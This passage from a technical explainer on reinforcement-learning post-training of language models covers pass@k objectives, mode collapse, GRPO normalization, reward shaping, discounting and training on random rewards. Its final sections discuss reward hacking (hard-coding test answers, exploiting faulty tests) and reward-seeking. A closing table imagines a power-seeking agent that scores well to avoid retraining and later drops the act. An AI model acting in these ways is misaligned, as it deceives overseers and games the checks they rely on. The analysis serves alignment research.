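| Llama 3.1 8B, programming | 67.4 | 72.8 | 63.6 | 79.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, grid puzzles | 2.0 | 8.2 | 26.7 | 44.5 |
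| Llama 3.1 8B, grid puzzles | 3.3 | 8.0 | 29.7 | 43.1 |

On mathematics and programming, training with k = 8 raised pass@16 by 5 to 11 points and lowered pass@1 by 1.5 to 4 points. On the puzzles, where ordinary training had stalled, it greatly improved both. Even at the best of several settings, an entropy bonus left pass@1 on the puzzles at 4% for Gemma and 8% for Llama. Walder and Karkhanis think pass@k training helped because it encouraged exploration.

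In another experiment, a model was trained with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then with k = 1. It succeeded more often when given several attempts than a model trained with k = 1 throughout, and did no worse with one attempt. So a designer who wants good single answers may still benefit from starting with a different objective. Both models date from 2024 and are small by current standards, so the size of the gains may not carry over.

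### How pass@k training can reduce pass@1

On any single prompt, the gradients of pass@k and pass@1 point in the same direction, because one is a positive multiple of the other. Training on one can still reduce the other. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to all prompts sharing the same network weights, so an update that helps with one prompt can hurt another.

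Suppose a model solves an easy problem 90% of the time and a hard one 5%, and a change to its weights would lower the first rate to 87% and raise the second to 6%. Average pass@1 would fall from 47.5% to 46.5%, but average pass@8 would rise from 66.8% to 69.5%. Eight attempts would still almost always solve the easy problem, and the chance that they solve the hard one would rise from 34% to 39%. Pass@8 training would therefore make this change, while pass@1 training would make the opposite one.

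Barakat and colleagues show that the pass@1 and pass@k gradients conflict exactly when the prompts whose improvement would lower average pass@1 outweigh the others under the pass@k weights. Hard prompts do not necessarily have this effect, and if no prompts do, there is no conflict. The researchers tested a model with 8 billion parameters on 86 mathematics problems that it rarely solved and 464 that it nearly always solved. Improving the hard problems tended to worsen average pass@1, and switching from equal weights to pass@k weights made the hard problems dominate instead of the easy ones. The test leaves out problems of middling difficulty and measures gradients only in the network's final layer, so it shows that the conflict can occur but not how often.

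In a more direct experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on pass@8 for 500 steps, in five runs, and tested it on 500 other problems. Pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, and pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The cosine between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they are opposite, went from 0.03 to −0.25. These figures compare the model with its state before training, not with a matching run trained on single attempts, so they don't show how much the choice of objective lowered pass@1.

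This account may also explain why both measures rose on the grid puzzles, where single-attempt success was 2% or 3% and the models had few solved puzzles to lose. Barakat and colleagues recommend checking, before raising k, whether the hard prompts in a training set conflict with the rest. They also suggest limiting the weights or combining the two objectives.

### Why expected return narrows behaviour

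Training on single attempts also tends to make a policy's successful answers more alike, even when they earn the same reward. In the extreme case, called *mode collapse*, the policy keeps only one or a few of many good answers. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that the objective itself causes this collapse, whereas a common explanation is that the policy explored too little.

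They consider a softmax policy that chooses directly among outcomes and follows the exact gradient in tiny steps. Let pᵢ be the probability of outcome i and aᵢ its advantage over the current average reward. Then for any two outcomes i and j,

rate of change of log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

The probabilities appear because the policy samples a common outcome more often and so reinforces it more often. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 50% of the time, correct answer B 30% of the time and a wrong answer 20% of the time. Correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, so the average reward is 0.8 and both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2. Training reinforces both, but it reinforces A faster, so the log of the ratio of A's probability to B's grows at a rate of 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.04.

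Sinha and colleagues call the growth of such ratios exponential and the collapse inevitable. For equally good answers, this overstates the speed. The advantage of a correct answer in this example equals the failure rate, so the drift weakens as the policy improves. Solving their equation for the example gives:

| Wrong answers | A's share of the correct answers |
|---|---|
| 20% | 62.5% |
| 1% | 79% |
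| 0.1% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 97% |

A run that ends with 1% wrong answers still gives B about a fifth of the time. The argument also holds only without a KL penalty, because the best policy under a penalty keeps equally rewarded answers in their original ratio.

An outcome may also start with an advantage unrelated to its quality. Sinha and colleagues built a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one with 35 routes and the other with 7. The policy found both early in training but ended up going to the one with 35 routes nearly every time, despite an entropy bonus.

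Language models seem to lose less variety than this in typical runs. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics, using six policy-gradient methods. They sorted the correct, validly reasoned solutions by strategy and calculated the effective number of strategies, which is the exponential of the entropy of the strategies' shares. This number is 2 when two strategies are used equally often and 1.4 when the split is 90/10.

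Every training run reduced this number. The smaller model kept between 83.7% and 99.9% of its original effective number, depending on the method, and the larger one kept between 85.9% and 96.2%. With GRPO, for example, the larger model kept 89.6%. When it gave its most likely answer, its accuracy on a standard set of problems doubled from 36.0% to 71.8%. Its chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts fell from 94.8% to 93.0%. One of the larger model's runs later broke down completely, and its figure comes from before that point. The study used one family of models, one run per method and a single pass through 8,000 problems. Longer training might narrow the solutions further.

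Yu and colleagues also found that average entropy per token doesn't reliably measure this kind of variety. One training method drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet its models kept 84% and 86% of their effective strategies. Failed responses had higher entropy than successful ones in all the models they compared, so a fall in overall entropy may only mean that the model makes fewer mistakes. High entropy may likewise come from varied wordings of the same strategy or from varied mistakes.

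### Paying for variety

Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by how often its outcome occurs. If six of eight responses give correct answer A and two give correct answer B, each A receives 1/0.75 = 1.33 and each B receives 1/0.25 = 4. Each answer then receives a total reward of 8, so A no longer has an advantage from being more common. In their analysis, the policy settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward.

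Dividing an outcome's reward r by its probability p makes the reward change with the policy. Since r/p is the derivative of Σ r log p with respect to p, the method in effect maximizes the sum of each outcome's reward times the log of its probability. Unlike maximizing expected return, this leaves some probability on inferior outcomes if their reward is positive. For example, rewards of 1, 1 and 0.5 lead to probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. A designer who wants only the best outcomes, in equal shares, has to give all others a reward of zero.

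HypoSpace is a benchmark in which each problem has a known set of valid hypotheses. Samples from a model trained with the method recovered 44% of these hypotheses for causal graphs, compared with 16% for ordinary GRPO. The figures were 90% against 32% for three-dimensional structures and 61% against 10% for logical rules. In a drug-design test with 10,000 evaluations, the method found 1,580 distinct molecules above a strict quality threshold, while an established method found 418.

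The gains depend on the settings. The 44% came from groups of 16 responses and a particular limit on the scaling. With groups of 4 the result was 18%, and with groups of 32 it ranged from 26% to 35%. The method also requires a way to count outcomes. If a mathematics problem has one right answer, every correct response has the same outcome, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the scaling, so the method does nothing to preserve different ways of reaching that answer.

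Hamid and colleagues reward variety directly. They score groups of four trajectories, multiplying each group's average reward by a measure of how different its members are. Every trajectory gets the same credit, so the hitchhiking that Zhang and colleagues try to remove is intentional here. An unsuccessful but unusual attempt is reinforced if it appears alongside successes, which may lead the policy to something new. They report higher success rates, and more problems solved with repeated attempts, in grid-world navigation tasks and a test of algorithmic creativity.

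The objective can also give a higher score to a group with fewer correct solutions. Suppose the measure of difference is the share of distinct methods in the group. Four correct solutions that all use one method score 1 × 0.25 = 0.25, while four attempts that each use a different method, two of them correct, score 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. GX-Chen and colleagues object to diversity bonuses for this reason. They also object to entropy bonuses, because these bonuses leave some probability on every action, however bad.

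The paper's own proposal treats the goal as uncertain. The designer supplies several reward functions, each with a probability. The model makes several attempts, and the objective is the average of each reward function's highest score among them, weighted by those probabilities. In the example of algebra and trial and error, each method has its own reward function, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The paper proves that if several equally likely reward functions each accept a different answer, and the model makes at least two attempts, the best policy gives all those answers equally often and never gives any other.

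In one test, a model was trained on mathematics with four reward functions, each of which accepted correct answers in a different range of lengths. Ordinary training produced answers mostly between 400 and 1,600 characters long. The new objective produced answers in all four ranges and solved as many problems. In another test, eight judges each had a target answer for every problem, and either six, three or one of the eight judges were right. In all three cases, the new objective handled the wrong judges better than ordinary training did.

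The method lets the designer control the mix of behaviours, but the designer has to supply more information. Four ranges were enough for answer length. A designer who wants several different proofs of a theorem would need reward functions that distinguish one proof idea from another, and would have to decide how likely each idea should be.

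## How a reward changes a policy

A reward changes a policy through several steps of arithmetic, which lose or alter some of what the designer meant by the numbers.

### Credit and blame

Suppose a language model solves algebra problems and gets a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. In a quarter of its solutions, it makes a sign error early on. Without the error, it gets 60% of answers right. With the error, it gets 20% right, because it sometimes corrects the mistake later. Overall it is right half the time, so if the baseline is the average reward, a right answer has an advantage of +0.5 and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.5.

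GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. One in five sign errors occurs in a solution that reaches the right answer, so the update makes that error more probable. Two in five solutions without a sign error still reach a wrong answer, and the update makes all of their correct lines less probable.

Over many attempts, both mistakes average out. In 100 attempts, about 25 contain the sign error. Of those, 5 are right and 20 are wrong, so their advantages add up to −7.5. The advantages of the other 75 add up to +7.5. An irrelevant habit, such as starting with "Let's see", is equally common in right and wrong solutions, so its total is zero on average, though in any one batch it may be positive or negative by chance.

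This takes more attempts when the habit does less harm. For the sign error, the random error in the average update shrinks to the size of the update itself after about seven attempts. If the habit lowered the success rate by 2 percentage points instead of 40, that would take about 3,300 attempts. An update from a batch of 256 attempts would make such a habit more likely 39% of the time.

Scoring each line as the model writes it seems an obvious remedy, but the timing of the reward is not enough. Suppose a checker deducts a point at the line with the error, and training credits each action with the rewards that follow it. The lines after the error then escape blame, but the correct lines before it do not. To judge a line on its own, one has to compare the chance of success before and after it, for instance by having the model finish the solution many times from each point. For a solution that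 recovers from its error, the result might be:

| Point in the solution | Chance of a right answer | Credit for the latest line |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first line | 50% | |
| After a correct first line | 60% | +0.1 |
| After the sign error | 20% | −0.4 |
| After the correction | 70% | +0.5 |
| After the right final answer | 100% | +0.3 |

The credits add up to 0.5, which is the advantage that end scoring gives to every line, including the error. The goal is still a correct final answer, but this method takes many extra attempts. Having a person or another model mark each line would take fewer, but the marks would then become part of the goal. For example, if each correct line earns a point, a ten-line solution scores higher than an equally good five-line one.

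### Baselines and group normalization

In the Stanford lecture's second training batch, the walking robot falls forwards, stumbles forwards, walks and runs. All four attempts earn a positive reward, so without a baseline the update would make even the fall more probable. If the robot covers 1, 2, 6 and 11 metres, subtracting the average of 5 as the baseline leaves −4, −3, +1 and +6, so the update discourages falling and stumbling. The lecture explains that subtracting a constant does not change the gradient on average and can make it less noisy.

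A reward encourages an action only if it is higher than what the policy's other behaviour earns, so a positive reward is not always enough. Adding 100 points to every score does not change the average policy update.

With a baseline alone, the size of the differences still matters, since doubling every reward doubles the update. GRPO removes this too, by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

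| Rewards in a group of four | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 | 0.433 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| 0, 0, 0, 100 | 25 | 43.3 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.49, 0.51 | 0.495 | 0.00866 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, −1000 | −249.25 | 433.4 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |

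In the last two groups, the size of the penalty makes no difference, although a designer who sets a penalty of 1,000 for deleting a user's files may believe that this makes deletion a thousand times worse than a failed task. If a reward model scores three responses at 0.49 and one at 0.51, the gap may be noise, yet it moves the policy as much as the gap between failure and success. When one response in a group of G succeeds and the rest fail, the advantage of the success is √(G − 1), or 2.65 in a group of eight, regardless of how large its reward is.

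When a group contains three or more distinct scores, the sizes of the gaps between them affect the advantages, but one extreme score can make the others' advantages nearly equal. Rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. If the best response scores 100 instead of 3, the advantages become −0.60, −0.58, −0.55 and +1.73. The response that scored 2 now loses probability and is treated almost the same as the one that scored 0.

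The division also changes the objective. For right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation in a large group is close to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the chance that one response is right. The average update for a prompt is then

∇p / √(p(1 − p)),

which is the gradient of 2 arcsin(√p). Training therefore maximizes the average of this function over the prompts and not the average success rate. Under it, raising a success rate from 1% to 2%, or from 98% to 99%, is worth about four times as much as raising one from 50% to 51%.

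A designer who wants the size of a reward to matter can subtract the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. A penalty of 1,000 then has its full effect, but a single group that contains it can outweigh the rest of the batch in the update.

### Behaviour that never occurs in training

A score affects the policy only if the scored behaviour occurs in an attempt. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* by rewarding language models for producing an exact film quotation beginning "life is like a box of chocolates". They first fine-tuned a copy of each model on text that included the quotation. The table shows how often the original and fine-tuned versions produced the quotation in 10,000 samples, before and after reinforcement learning.

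| Model | Fine-tuned on the quotation: before | After | Unmodified: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% | 100% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75% | 99.6% | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04% | 98.7% | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% | 92.5% | 0.31% | 0.71% |

All eight runs had the same goal. The unmodified Qwen3-8B, one of the two largest models tested, never produced the quotation, so it never earned the reward and learned nothing. Clay and colleagues also trained a third version of each model to avoid the quotation, and all four stayed at zero.

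Penalties have the same limitation. If a coding agent never deletes a user's files during training, a penalty for deletion never applies, and a penalty of 10 produces the same policy as a penalty of 10,000. The agent's tendency to delete files may still change, because all its behaviour depends on the same network weights, but the penalty does not cause that change. For the penalty to have an effect, the designer has to include situations in which the agent sometimes deletes files. The starting policy and the training situations are therefore as much a part of the specification as the reward.

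Partial credit can help when success is rare. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The task is to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. One solution is to factor the expression into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y) and count the pairs that make each factor zero. There are 67 for the first and 51 for the second, and one pair is counted twice, so the answer is 117. The model answered correctly 3.9% of the time before training and 10.2% after training with a reward for the right final answer. Accuracy reached 92.2% when another language model gave increasing partial credit for reaching each of five steps in the solution.

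Clay and colleagues' experiment does not quite support their conclusion that a sufficiently detailed and accurate reward can teach behaviour that the starting model has almost no chance of producing. The starting model was right 3.9% of the time, which gave it a 99% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts. A version trained to avoid the right answer started at 0% and stayed there, even with partial credit. Its average reward rose to about 0.6, so it relearned some of the steps but never combined them into a full solution. The model was also tested on the same problem it was trained on, and few designers can list the steps of a correct solution in advance. Li and colleagues tried fractional test scores on code, which were a much rougher guide to progress and brought no reliable gain.

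### Bonuses for progress

Partial credit is a form of *reward shaping*, in which a designer adds rewards to guide the agent towards the goal. The danger is that the agent may get more reward by collecting the added rewards than by finishing the task.

In the four-square grid, the robot starts in A and earns 10 for entering the dock in D. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for every move that brings it closer to the dock and subtracts nothing for moving away. With γ = 0.9, going straight to the dock through B returns 3 + 0.9 × (3 + 10) = 14.7. Moving back and forth between A and B forever earns 3 points on every other move, for a total of 3/(1 − 0.81) = 15.8, so the best policy never docks. With a bonus of 1, the direct route would return more than the loop at γ = 0.9, but not at γ = 0.99, where the loop would return 50.3 and the direct route 11.9. Randløv and Alstrøm had this problem in 1998,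 when an agent that earned a reward for riding a bicycle towards a goal learned to ride in circles.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to bonuses that lack a particular form and described the form that avoids them. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which should be higher in more promising states. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

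F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole attempt, the discounted bonuses are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + … + (γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁))

= γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the potential is zero when the attempt ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on where the agent started, so the bonuses add the same constant to every policy's expected return and don't change how the policies rank.

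For the robot, let Φ be minus the number of moves left to the dock, so that Φ is −2 in A, −1 in B and 0 in D. Moving from A to B then earns 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1, and moving back earns −0.8. Going straight to the dock earns bonuses of 1.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 2. Going from A to B, back to A, to B again and then to the dock earns 1.1 − 0.72 + 0.891 + 0.729, which is also 2, so the detour adds no bonus and delays the 10 points for docking.

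Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, any change without this form can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. A designer who knows the environment can still make some of these changes safely, such as adding the bonus of 1.

The cancellation also limits how much shaping can help a policy-gradient method. Bonuses that add the same constant to every policy's expected return add nothing to the gradient of that return. When training credits each action with the rewards that follow it, the bonuses after time t add up to −Φ(sₜ), so they act as a baseline. A good potential makes the updates less noisy, but if the robot never reaches the dock, potential-based bonuses will not lead it there on average. The line-by-line credits for the algebra solution work this way, with the chance of a right answer as the potential.

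Shaping can do more for algorithms that estimate each action's value. Wiewiora (2003) proved that some of these algorithms make the same updates with potential-based bonuses as they would without them if the potential were added to their initial estimates. The bonuses thus give them a head start, which fades as they learn the true values.

A bonus that changes the average policy gradient must also change the objective. This explains both why partial credit worked in Clay and colleagues' experiments and why it had a side effect. On the film quotation, they also tried a reward based on edit distance, the number of character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to reach the target. Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50% with this reward, compared with 10% under the all-or-nothing reward. But the version already fine-tuned on the quotation ended up producing the exact quotation less often than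 it did under the all-or-nothing reward, probably because a near miss earned almost as much as an exact match.

Designers often choose simpler bonuses that lack the guarantee. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023), a study of a running humanoid robot, reports that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on such bonuses. Designers can also easily lose the guarantee by accident. If a time limit ends an attempt while the robot is beside the dock and the designer forgets to set the final potential to zero, the robot keeps some credit for having come close.

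### What the discount factor does in practice

In theory, the discount factor γ specifies how much less a later reward is worth, but the update that most software computes uses γ slightly differently.

The exact gradient of the discounted return uses γ twice. It discounts the rewards that follow an action, and it multiplies the whole term for an action at time t by γᵗ, because later rewards are worth less when valued from the start. With γ = 0.99, a choice at step 500 has a weight of only 0.0066. Most designers want the agent to act well at step 500 too, so software usually leaves out the second factor. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, found that all eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library omit it, and that only one of the eight accompanying papers mentions the omission.

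One might suppose that the resulting update maximizes some other sensible objective. Nota and Thomas proved that it need not be the gradient of any function at all. In their counterexample, the agent makes at most two choices. It continues with probability p and otherwise stops with nothing. If it continues, it takes a reward of 1 with probability q and otherwise gets nothing. Each probability has its own parameter, θ₁ for p and θ₂ for q, through the same S-shaped formula as in the one-parameter policy, so p changes with θ₁ at the rate p(1 − p), and q with θ₂ at the rate q(1 − q). The usual update is

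for θ₁: γ × p(1 − p) × q

for θ₂: p × q(1 − q).

The update for θ₁ contains γ because the reward is one step away from the first choice. The exact discounted gradient would have γ in both lines, and the undiscounted gradient would have it in neither.

If these two expressions were the slopes of some smooth function, differentiating the first with respect to θ₂ would give the same result as differentiating the second with respect to θ₁, because the order of differentiation makes no difference. Instead, the results are

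γ × p(1 − p) × q(1 − q) and p(1 − p) × q(1 − q).

These are equal only if γ = 1. For any smaller γ, no function has these slopes, just as a walker can't follow a loop on a hillside and finish higher than the start.

Nota and Thomas also give a case in which the update leads to the worst possible policy. The agent chooses between X and Y twice, and must use the same probability of choosing X both times. At the first choice, X earns 1 and Y loses 1. At the second, X loses 2 but leads to a reward of 100, and Y earns 2 but leads to a loss of 100. Always choosing X is best both for the undiscounted return (99, against −99 for always choosing Y) and for the discounted return with γ = 0, which counts only the first reward. But with γ = 0, the usual update uses only the immediate reward of each choice and weights the two choices equally. The immediate rewards favour X by 2 at the first choice and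 Y by 4 at the second, so the policy ends up always choosing Y.

Nobody would use γ = 0 for such a task, but Nota and Thomas say that similar examples exist for values such as 0.99 when tasks are long. They note that the proof covers the plain update, not every algorithm built on it. Methods that leave out the factor work well in practice, for reasons that remain unclear. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the usual update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the *undiscounted* return. On that view, γ is mainly a limit on how far ahead training counts rewards when it credits an action, rather than a statement of how patient the agent should be. With γ = 1, the usual choice for language models, the discrepancy disappears.

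### Training on random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Rewards for right answers raised its accuracy by 29.1 percentage points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. The gain from random rewards is surprising because, when a coin toss decides the reward, every response has an expected advantage of zero. The average policy gradient is then also zero, so one would expect the policy to drift without improving.

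*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain from uninformative rewards to *clipping*, a safeguard in GRPO. Once an update has changed a token's probability by more than a set fraction, usually 20%, the algorithm stops pushing it further in that direction. A token with a probability of 0.5 can therefore rise to about 0.6 before clipping takes effect, while one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012. On this account, clipping favours whatever the model already tends to do. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math wrote its reasoning as code, without running it, in 65% of its responses, and those responses were more often correct. After training on uninformative rewards, the share exceeded 90%. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, which lack this habit, often gained nothing.

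Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with and without clipping. Clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens at any point, and accuracy often rose without it and sometimes fell with it. They calculate that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. Clipping made the policy less random, but this did not reliably improve its answers. They think a model gains from random rewards if it is already strong on the training problems, because then few of the responses rewarded by chance are wrong.

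Memorization may also explain the gain, since Qwen2.5-Math may have seen the test problems before. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that the model completed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems word for word when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs of memorized answers in Qwen models but not in Llama or OLMo. Format may also explain part of the gain. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that the official chat template sharply lowers the untrained Qwen model's scores, and that training largely restores them to their level without the template.

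Memory cannot fully explain the gains from random rewards, because Mao and colleagues saw large gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They first trained an OLMo 2 snapshot from the end of pre-training, which solved 2.5% of the problems. Rewards for right answers raised its accuracy by 79.5 points on average, while random rewards raised it by only 4.3. For a slightly later snapshot, which started at 13.5%, random rewards added 26.8 points on average. Results varied widely across the eight runs, with four finishing between 59% and 77.5% and the others gaining far less. Across twelve snapshots from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three snapshots gained more than 10 points.

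The choice of prompts also matters. Clay and colleagues gave random rewards to Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 100 mathematics prompts, and its mathematics scores rose. On 10,000 varied prompts, it improved very little on one mathematics test and got worse on another. They also gave random rewards to an OLMo 3 model. After training on 100 mathematics prompts, its accuracy on grade-school arithmetic fell from 86% to about 32%, while its general knowledge and ability to follow instructions hardly changed. With 10,000 mixed prompts, all three collapsed. Clay and colleagues infer that a narrow set of prompts strengthens whatever the model already tends to do on those prompts, right or wrong. The narrow sets were also a hundred times smaller than the varied ones, so repetition may account for some of the difference.

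*Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open, because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings. The explanations are also compatible, and each may be right for some models. They all attribute the gain to the starting policy, the prompts or the algorithm, since a coin toss contains no information about which answers are right.

Random rewards improved Qwen's MATH-500 score by almost three quarters as much as correct rewards did. Correct rewards may improve the model in a different way, however, so it is doubtful that the same share of their gain had nothing to do with the reward. On the 2025 AIME problems, which are newer than the model, the gains from random rewards largely vanished. The three-quarters figure also doesn't apply to models in general. For the OLMo 2 snapshot from the end of pre-training, nearly all of the gain depended on correct rewards.

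A rise in a test score after training is thus weak evidence that the reward caused it. Shao and colleagues recommend training a second copy on uninformative rewards as a control, and testing any new method on several families of models. Changing the prompt is a control that takes less compute. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, they report that one "spurious" prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's result on MATH-500 by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who checked the starting scores in several papers against standardized evaluations, argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat good prompting of the original model.

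## Why rewarding behaviour leaves a policy's aims open

The policy gradient depends on what an agent did, how probable each action was and what reward followed. It contains no term for what led the agent to act that way. Two policies that give every action the same probability in every situation that comes up in training earn the same expected return, and each reward implies the same change in their action probabilities. They may still act quite differently in other situations.

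A policy's *aim* here means whatever its behaviour keeps tracking when circumstances change. Even a reward that scores every training attempt correctly can leave the aim undetermined.

### A dock that is always red

A robot chooses one of two objects and drives to it. In training, one object is always a red charging dock and the other a grey box, and the robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the dock. The policy has one weight for docks and one for red things. An object's score is the sum of the weights that apply to it, and the log-odds of choosing one object over the other are the difference between their scores. The red dock scores w_dock + w_red, and the grey box scores 0.

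Both weights apply whenever the dock is present, so every update changes them equally, by α × r × (y − p), as in the one-parameter policy. Training raises their sum but does not change their difference. The table shows two policies before and after training has raised each weight by 2. Its last column describes a choice that never occurs in training.

| Policy | w_dock | w_red | Chooses red dock over grey box | Chooses blue dock over red ball |
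|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, before training | 0 | 1 | 73% | 27% |
| First, after training | 2 | 3 | 99% | 27% |
| Second, before training | 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| Second, after training | 3 | 2 | 99% | 73% |

The two policies behave identically throughout training, but one mostly pursues red things and the other mostly pursues docks. The difference comes entirely from their starting weights. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* treats such underspecified cognition as a special case of a rich-get-richer effect, in which what a model learns depends on the strategies it tries at the start.

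What the policy learns to aim for also depends on how the network represents its surroundings. Suppose both weights start at zero but the signal for red is twice as strong. The red weight then grows twice as fast, and each unit of it has twice the effect on the robot's choice. Once the robot chooses the red dock 99% of the time, it chooses the blue dock over the red ball only 5% of the time.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known case of this kind. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. The reward was correct, but nothing in training had distinguished "get the coin" from "go right".

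Varying the training situations helps narrow down a policy's aims. If some docks are blue and some balls are red, training lowers the weight on red whenever it leads the robot to a ball. But the aim of being scored well goes with high reward in every possible training situation, because a designer can't build a task in which the higher-scoring behaviour gets the lower score. For this reason, Højmark and colleagues doubt that more varied training would remove *reward-seeking*, or choosing actions because they are expected to be scored well.

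### Is reward what a trained policy pursues?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily produce reward-seekers, even though it maximizes reward. His argument, now known by the slogan "reward is not the optimization target", concerns policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO.

Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and each press triggers an update. The update strengthens whatever computations led the robot to put the rubbish in the bin. Those computations were probably about the rubbish, the bin and the robot's arm, since the robot was dealing with these at the time. If no computation about the button contributed to the action, the update won't strengthen one. A robot that later works out what the button does would then have no particular reason to press it. If the robot aims to put rubbish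 in the bin, it would have a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to press buttons instead.

Turner also rejected the argument that selecting policies for high reward must yield policies that aim at reward. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but most people do not treat that as their main goal. Selecting for reward equally selects for anything that always accompanies it, such as reaching the dock or the red object. Theorems about convergence to an optimal policy do not settle the question either, because they typically require the agent to keep trying every action, which no real-world agent does.

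He also concluded that a reward is better understood as a tool for shaping a policy than as a measure of how good an outcome is. Baselines support this view to some extent, since they make a score count only relative to other scores.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human preferences, replied that a policy with a good understanding of the world will score higher if it picks the actions it expects to be rewarded than if it tries to do the task. He therefore expected training to favour such policies over time. Suppose 50 of 1,000 programming problems have a faulty test that rejects correct programs. A policy that always writes correct programs scores 950, while one that always writes what the tests accept scores 1,000. The two score the same on the other 950 problems, but on these 50 every update favours the second. Christiano also thought the comparison with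 people was weak, because human brains do much besides reinforcement learning.

Turner answered that a higher score explains why training would favour a policy once it exists, but not how training arrives at that policy. If the agent never acts on thoughts about reward, the 50 faulty tests can't reinforce such thoughts.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether, in a given training run, the reward ever diverges from the intended task and whether the starting policy ever acts on considerations about reward. Such divergence is common in practice. In 2025, Turner conceded much of the point about starting policies. He had been thinking of agents that begin knowing nothing, but a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about rewards, graders and AI systems that pursue reward. It may produce reasoning about reward from the first update, and training can reinforce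 that reasoning.

He still held the thesis. In his view, much of what people call reward hacking, such as hard-coding expected test answers, is an unintended solution that a model can learn without aiming at reward. He predicted that ordinary training would not produce a system that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward, and that interferes with the reward signal to get that reward.

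A further objection is that the choice of algorithm guarantees little about whether the trained policy optimizes reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* points out that a simple policy-gradient method may train a network containing a learning or planning algorithm, which may itself optimize reward. An algorithm that plans for reward may also produce a policy that doesn't. This weakens any claim about policy-gradient methods as a class, though it doesn't show how often they produce policies that optimize reward.

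### What selection favours

The *behavioural selection model*, a 2025 framework, is an attempt to state what both sides can accept. It treats a network as containing many patterns of computation, each influencing some of the network's actions. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it produces causes training to strengthen it. To predict which patterns will gain influence, one asks what each would do in training and how well that behaviour would score.

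Take a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. Several quite different aims would lead a capable agent to the maximum:

| What the agent aims at | Why it scores well in training | What it might do later |
|---|---|---|
| A high score | The score is the goal | Whatever it expects a grader to approve |
| Something far in the future, such as power | A high score keeps the aim from being trained away | Drop the act when that serves the long-term aim |
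| A mixture of narrow aims, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model | Together they cover everything the reward measures | Depends on which of them apply |

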